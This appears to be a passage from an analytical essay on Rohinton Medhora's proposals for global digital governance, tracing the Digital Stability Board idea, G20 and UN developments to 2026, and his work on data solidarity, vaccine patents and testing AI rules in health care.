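Medhora returned to the subject in late 2022, as Indonesia was handing the G20 presidency to India, in *G20 in 2023*, a collection edited by D'Souza, Jain and John (2022). He and Paul Samson, his successor as CIGI's president, reviewed Indonesia's year, in which digital ministers had managed only a chair's summary instead of a joint statement, and addressed their proposals to India.

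They again argued for a DSB but had little confidence in the G20, which they thought had the right members but was "in disarray". The G20's working group on the digital economy, set up in 2021, took a new agenda from each year's chair and had produced few results. So they also suggested smaller steps, such as pooling data within one sector, starting with health research, and agreeing on how to use electronic signatures in contracts.

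Medhora was more cautious about standards than he had been a year earlier. He and Samson cited a 1968 standard for the size of shipping containers, which observers credit with much of the later growth in trade. But they noted that companies lead most standard-setting, and that companies formed some 435 consortia in information technology alone between 1998 and 2012. They were not sure the G20 could bring this process under control. That doubt weakens the 2021 plan, which made standards the Board's first job.

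India did not adopt the DSB. At their New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders instead welcomed a voluntary framework for digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems such as digital identity and payments. India was already strong in this area.

By then, the idea had supporters in Europe. In *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems* (2022), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, a group led by Pascal Lamy, a former head of the WTO, and Bruno Liebhaberg recommended a DSB that would report to the G20. They presented it to President Emmanuel Macron of France in November 2022, according to HKU Law's *Digital Sovereignty and the Normativity of Data Governance* (2023). Their Board would monitor business practices and outline policy options, a lighter task than reviewing the platforms' compliance. CERRE later called the proposed body a "Global Digital Board".

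Medhora still supported the DSB in May 2025, in the third lecture of *The Invisible Economy*. The Institute for New Economic Thinking lists his essay with Owen as reading for that lecture, alongside a 2021 book chapter by Fay on governing platforms.

### A new body, a reformed one or a coalition

Fay and Medhora give three reasons for creating a new organisation. The IMF and the World Bank are busy, no existing institution covers all the issues, and creating one would signal that governments took the issues seriously. The second reason is the strongest. The signal would mean little if governments then ignored the organisation, and adding another body could worsen the fragmentation it is supposed to reduce.

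Fay and Medhora's own colleagues were unsure about the proposed DSB. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Diagnosing the international governance issues created by the data-driven economy* summarises a discussion CIGI held on the question. Thirteen of the 20 participants, including Fay and Medhora, were affiliated with CIGI. The participants broadly agreed that current arrangements were inadequate but split over whether to update existing institutions or create new ones. They doubted that the United Nations or even a reformed WTO could play a critical role. They were also sceptical that governments could create new international organisations, although they thought a DSB could house many of their other proposals.

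The history of the FSB supports the case for reform. In 2009 leaders enlarged an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, and gave it a stronger mandate. Medhora and Samson obscure this precedent by writing that the Forum dates from after the crisis, though Fay and Medhora described the sequence correctly in 2021.

The Global Partnership on AI may be the closest digital equivalent to the old Forum. The discussion's participants considered this group of governments a promising model. In 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's, which gave it access to an experienced staff and a tradition of reviewing members' policies. But China belongs to neither, so strengthening the partnership would leave out one of the three spheres, while a G20 board would at least include China from the start.

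Other writers would begin with willing countries or regulators. Social Europe's *A digitally networked world* proposes a hub that helps governments, businesses and users design rules together, without a central authority. FEPS's *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (2026) sets out a partnership between Europe and countries of the Global South, building on agreements at the United Nations. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to cooperate so that they wouldn't have to accept terms set by larger ones.

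Medhora and Samson called coalitions "less efficient but still effective", and wanted the G20 to support the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, which covers data flows and digital trade. South Korea joined it in 2024. Small groups can agree on matters such as electronic invoices fairly quickly, but they have less influence over a company whose home government isn't a member. So Medhora's preference for the G20 makes most sense for rules on the largest platforms.

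### What exists in December 2026

Governments have not created a DSB, but since 2024 they have set up bodies that do parts of its proposed work. In September 2024 the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. It provided for a working group on data governance, with equal numbers of government and non-government members, to report by the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. The group's task is to recommend common principles and ways for national data systems to work together. It has no power to set standards, so it performs only a modest form of the DSB's coordinating function.

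The General Assembly went further on AI in August 2025, when it established a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on the risks and benefits of AI each year, much like the flagship annual report that Fay and Medhora had in mind. But it can't demand a company's data, and military AI is outside its remit. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The Dialogue lets governments compare policies, which partly covers the DSB's role of spreading good practice. Its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026.

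Monitoring is weaker. Since 2025 the OECD has published AI companies' own accounts of how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct, but it doesn't audit those accounts. Experiments with regulation remain mostly national or European. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes for AI companies, but no global body runs joint trials as the DSB would.

The G20 has moved away from Medhora's plan. In September 2025 the United States rejected a declaration by the group's digital ministers in Cape Town, so South Africa could issue only a chair's statement, according to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025). The United States took over the presidency that December. The Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026) quotes its priorities, which included new technologies but also "limiting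 regulatory burdens". CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that finance ministers meeting in North Carolina at the end of August 2026 backed investment in AI and digital infrastructure and called for responsible innovation.

Britain holds the presidency in 2027 and wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks resemble the monitoring and risk assessment that Fay and Medhora proposed. But the compact would be a set of commitments with no permanent board to oversee them, and it focuses mainly on human control of AI rather than on who owns data and profits from it. Britain will also need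 the agreement of the United States, which refused to endorse even a ministerial declaration in 2025.

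## Health data and AI as a first test of shared rules, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Medhora joined an international commission on digital technology and health. He had worked on the subject for several years by 2022, when he and Samson suggested that the G20 start with small steps such as pooling data for health research. All his co-authors on AI in 2024 were connected to the commission.

### The Lancet and Financial Times Commission

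The medical journal *The Lancet* and the *Financial Times* set up the Commission on Governing Health Futures 2030 in October 2019. Its two chairs were Ilona Kickbusch, a global health scholar in Geneva, and Anurag Agrawal, who worked at a genomics institute in Delhi. They signed the launch notice, *Governing health futures 2030* (2019), with editors from both publications. The 17 other members included Medhora, Soumya Swaminathan of the World Health Organization (WHO) and Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD. The Wellcome Trust and Germany's development agency helped fund the work, and each had an employee on the commission.

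Their task was to examine how digital technology and AI could help countries reach universal health coverage, under which everyone can get the care they need without financial hardship. They focused especially on people aged 25 and under.

Kickbusch, Piselli and colleagues argued in their final report, *The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on governing health futures 2030* (2021), that digital technology now shapes people's health much as income and housing do. A villager with a phone signal can consult a distant doctor, and a teenager's social media feed may put her off a vaccine. Kickbusch and colleagues admitted that the evidence had large gaps, including on how screens affect children, but wanted governments to act as a precaution. Precaution can also harm patients, though, when it delays a useful tool.

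The commissioners asked governments to treat digital technology as an influence on health, earn public trust by regulating powerful companies, adopt "data solidarity" for health data, and invest in the basics of digital health care. Many of their recommendations had deadlines. By 2023 governments were to agree, under WHO, on how to classify and share health data. By 2025 each country was to have a strategy for protecting health and digital rights, and by 2030 it was to have institutions that look after health data on the public's behalf.

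Governments missed the first deadline. In December 2025, HealthAI's *AI Governance in Health Report 2025* still described "divergent data regimes" and overlapping attempts at coordination. The commissioners had earlier read the digital health strategies of ten African countries with young populations. They found that none addressed children specifically and only Tanzania's included a commitment to explore technologies such as AI.

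In the report, Kickbusch and her co-authors, including Medhora, thought a global agreement on digital governance unlikely and favoured building on existing initiatives over spending years negotiating new rules. This fits poorly with Medhora's other work on international institutions, since he and Fay called for a Digital Stability Board in the same year. All 20 authors contributed to the report's main messages, but they did not record who wrote which part, so the report is weak evidence of Medhora's own opinion.

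### Data solidarity and a hospital's records

Suppose a public hospital gives a company 500,000 chest scans, with its doctors' diagnoses, and the company trains a tool to detect lung cancer early. Someone could leak the hospital's patient records or work out whose they are. The tool may also perform badly on patients elsewhere who are unlike those in the scans. The company takes the profit, while taxpayers, who paid for the scanners and the doctors, may have to pay again to use the tool.

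Data solidarity is an approach to data rules that seeks to share such benefits and risks fairly across society. The political scientist Barbara Prainsack and four colleagues developed it with the Commission's financial support. In *Data solidarity*, Prainsack, El-Sayed, Forgó and colleagues (2022) sort each use of data by its value to the public and its risk. Applied to the hospital's scans, their scheme might work like this:

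| What the company wants to do | Public value | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the cancer tool inside the hospital's secure computers | High | Low | The government helps, with money or simpler procedures |
| Copy patients' full, named records to its own servers to train the same tool | High | High | The project waits until the company reduces the risk |
| Use anonymous totals to decide where to sell its scanners | Low | Low | The project goes ahead, and the company shares its profit |
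| Sell advertisers a list of patients who probably smoke | Low | High | The law forbids it, with heavy fines |

In all four cases, people who suffer harm could turn to a "harm mitigation body". It would help them even if they could not prove who was at fault, or if nobody had broken the law.

The scheme is least clear about the most likely case, a tool that is both valuable to the public and profitable. In their chart, Prainsack and her colleagues mention profit sharing only for uses of low public value, but in their text they require it wherever companies profit from data. The University of Cape Town's *What is Data Solidarity?* (2025) calls such sharing an obligation, not charity, and lists taxes, benefit-sharing agreements and investment in public services as ways to share profits. If the cancer tool made €20 million a year, a 5 percent share would return €1 million. Someone would still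 have to decide whether the money went to the hospital, the national health service or patients in poorer countries.

### Consent and ownership

A rule based on consent would require the hospital to ask each patient for permission. This protects people who object, but few patients can foresee what a company will do with a scan in ten years. One person's consent can also expose someone else, since a genome reveals much about the donor's siblings. In their white paper, also called *Data Solidarity*, Prainsack and her colleagues add that individual control leaves each patient to face a powerful company alone.

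Treating data as property would let patients sell their scans. If the company paid €1 million for all 500,000, each patient would get €2 and might lose any say over later uses. The patient also may not be the only rightful owner, because a doctor's diagnosis makes a scan much more valuable.

In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned doctors of kidney damage. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had not properly informed the patients. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal blocked a claim on behalf of all of them because their lawyers could not show that every one had a viable case. A harm mitigation body could have considered patients' complaints one by one, without the cost of a lawsuit.

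The main difficulty with data solidarity is deciding what counts as public value. Companies tend to exaggerate the benefits of their products, and a government might claim that tracking protesters has public value. Since October 2023 the University of Vienna has offered an online assessment tool called PLUTO. *Data solidarity* (El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack, 2025) presents the tool as a way to put the idea into practice. Its questionnaire makes the judgement more consistent, but someone independent of both the company and the government still has to check the answers.

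Another objection is that solidarity could become an excuse for ignoring people who refuse to share their data. More than a million people in England opted out in one month in 2021, when the health service planned to collect family doctors' records centrally. Supporters can reply that the Commission made greater personal control one of the three components of data solidarity. That answers the objection in principle, but the data becomes less representative as more people refuse.

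The European Union's compromise is the European Health Data Space, a law in force since March 2025. It will let researchers and companies apply to use health records for approved purposes without asking each patient. Patients can opt out, and nobody may use the records for advertising or to set insurance terms. Most of these rules apply from 2029. Like data solidarity, the law supports useful projects and bans harmful ones, but companies will pay fees to cover costs and need not share their profits.

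### Vaccines and "The Lost Lessons of the Pandemic"

In September 2023, Medhora discussed a similar problem under his own name in *The Lost Lessons of the Pandemic*, an essay for Project Syndicate. He argued that scientists had responded brilliantly to COVID-19, while governments had failed to change the rules that determine who benefits from inventions. Public money had paid for decades of research behind the mRNA vaccines, then for faster trials and advance orders. Companies therefore took little of the risk, in his view, but kept the patents and negotiated prices in secret.

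In a version for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *What Has the World Learned from COVID-19?*, he pointed out that South Africa, with about a quarter of the European Union's income per person, had paid more than twice the EU's price for the AstraZeneca vaccine. Africa made about 1 percent of the vaccines it needed, and the African Union's target of 60 percent by 2040 depended heavily on foreign money.

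Sunder and Sun (2023), in *Intellectual Property and "The Lost Year" of COVID-19 Deaths*, report that manufacturers had produced 10 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2021, but only 4 percent of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated. They also cite an estimate that vaccines saved nearly 20 million lives that year, and they partly credit intellectual property with encouraging companies to develop them.

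In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend IP rights on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. In June 2022, its members agreed to a much narrower waiver that made it easier for developing countries to produce and export patented vaccines without the patent owner's permission. It left out tests and treatments, and came after the worst shortages had passed.

A full and early waiver might not have solved the problem. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers how to make the vaccine. A South African company, Afrigen, produced a laboratory-scale copy only in early 2022. India's Serum Institute had both a licence and the know-how to make AstraZeneca's vaccine, but poor countries still went short when India held back exports during its own outbreak in 2021. Medhora's argument about the terms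 of public funding is stronger. Governments could have made their research funding and vaccine orders conditional on companies sharing know-how and supplying poor countries.

Medhora also discussed QS-21, an ingredient that helps a promising tuberculosis vaccine work better. It comes from a Chilean tree that Indigenous people have long cultivated, and he asked what they would receive if the vaccine sold worldwide. Patients could also ask what they would receive when their scans are used to train a commercial tool.

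### Trying the rules in health first

The Commission's successor is the Digital Transformations for Health Lab, which Kickbusch directs at the University of Geneva. Medhora is a founding member. Agrawal and Medhora (2024) proposed that governments try out their AI rules in a single sector. The Lab published their working paper, *Apply new AI governance regimes to health first to test their benefits*, in January 2024.

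Agrawal and Medhora began by comparing national approaches. China had written separate rules for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms. The European Union had sorted AI by risk and banned practices such as social scoring. The United States had divided regulation among federal agencies, and Canada had proposed a law that left key terms undefined and exempted government departments. In January 2025, Canada's bill died when Parliament's session ended, and President Trump revoked the executive order they had cited on sharing safety tests of medical AI.

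Agrawal and Medhora complained that AI laws did not distinguish between uses. This is hard to reconcile with their own description of the European law, which bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not everywhere. They were more persuasive in arguing that general principles give a hospital little guidance on what to do with a particular tool.

Agrawal and Medhora chose health because both the benefits and the dangers are large. Demand for care far exceeds supply, so AI that could safely work alone would help most where doctors are scarce. Regulators had allowed AI to work alone only in narrow cases, such as picking out normal chest X-rays and passing the rest to a doctor. Many tools perform worse on patients unlike those in their training data. Agrawal and Medhora objected that the law usually left the doctor responsible for the result.

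They blamed part of the problem on rules that forbid any change to an algorithm after approval. This description was already out of date for the United States, where Congress had allowed regulators in December 2022 to approve a plan for future updates.

Better tools require data from more kinds of patients, but disputes over ownership make much of it unavailable. Agrawal and Medhora wrote that European patients own their data, while American patients have only privacy rights. European law, however, gives people rights over their personal data without making them owners, and it doesn't cover truly anonymous data. India allows wide use of records without names, though Agrawal and Medhora doubted that anyone could make a genome fully anonymous.

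Their method was to choose a goal that almost everyone accepts, such as faster and more accurate medical imaging, and work backwards to the rules it requires. They would start with a data trust, an arrangement to pool data for an agreed purpose and share the benefits.

Suppose hospitals in Kenya, India and France want a tool that finds tuberculosis on X-rays. They first agree on how to label the images, then appoint trustees to decide who may use them. A developer could train the tool by federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes. Researchers have shown that those changes can sometimes reveal the original data, so the trustees would still need security rules. In return, the hospitals might get the finished tool at cost.

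Agrawal and Medhora's other example, understanding the structure of every known protein, shows how much shared data can achieve. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, after training its AlphaFold system on a public archive that scientists had been adding to since 1971. Hospital records will be a much harder test because, unlike protein data, they contain private information about patients.

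### The 2024 brief to the G20

In August 2024 T20 Brasil, the think-tank group advising Brazil's G20 presidency, published *Enacting a solidarity-based approach to AI and data governance* by Louise Holly, Prainsack and Medhora. Holly had worked in the Commission's secretariat. The brief reuses much of the January paper's survey of national laws, but its proposal centres on data solidarity, which Agrawal and Medhora had mentioned only briefly.

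Holly, Prainsack and Medhora argued that, of the three digital spheres, only Europe has laws that give individuals much control over their data, and that even these laws do little about the imbalance of power. They asked the G20 to adopt data solidarity as a common basis for rules on both data and AI. G20 members would support valuable uses, ban practices such as surveillance-based advertising, and return some commercial profits to the public.

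They also proposed an international trial in health, using the G20's existing programmes on digital health and digital public infrastructure. They wanted young people and other groups at risk to help write and monitor the rules, and more spending on digital education to prepare them to do so. This was a smaller request than Medhora had made in 2021. The brief does not mention the Digital Stability Board, and G20 members could have carried out most of its proposals through their own laws.

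The G20 did not adopt the data solidarity approach. Even within the T20, the task force on digital policy based its recommendations on "data justice" instead, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Agenda-setting and networked influence in digital policy*. Data justice concerns fairness in how data makes people visible and how others treat them as a result. The two ideas have much in common, but data solidarity is more specific about profits and compensation.

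### Does health teach lessons for general-purpose AI?

Health regulators mostly treat AI as a medical device. A company states what its product is for, tests it for that purpose and needs approval before selling it. A cancer tool suits this process well, because doctors can check its answers against biopsies.

Tools that do many things already strain the process. Participants in a workshop at Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, considered an algorithm that could find almost any abnormality on a chest X-ray. They concluded that companies could not afford separate clearance for each of hundreds of findings and might sell weaker products instead. If each finding needed a $300,000 study, a tool that recognised 200 findings would cost $60 million to clear. They suggested closer monitoring after sale as part of the answer.

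A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of uses. The same model can explain a blood test, draft a contract and write software. Its maker can also avoid medical approval by describing the product carefully. When OpenAI introduced a health service within ChatGPT in January 2026, it told users the service was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. A trial limited to approved medical devices would therefore miss much of the health advice people get from AI.

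Some practices from medicine should still transfer to other uses of AI. Developers of any model can test it on the different groups who will use it, report serious failures and keep monitoring it after release. A data trust could hold school records or court files as well as X-rays. Keeping a product off the market until it passes a test is harder to transfer, because most countries have no regulator with that authority over general-purpose models.

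Starting with one sector also does little about dangers that are not specific to any sector, such as a model that helps criminals break into computers. The European Union has added separate duties for makers of general-purpose models to deal with such dangers, and these duties began to apply in August 2025. Both of Medhora's 2024 texts mention in passing a hypothetical point at which AI becomes uncontrollable, but he does not appear to have written further about loss of human control or the risks of the most capable models.
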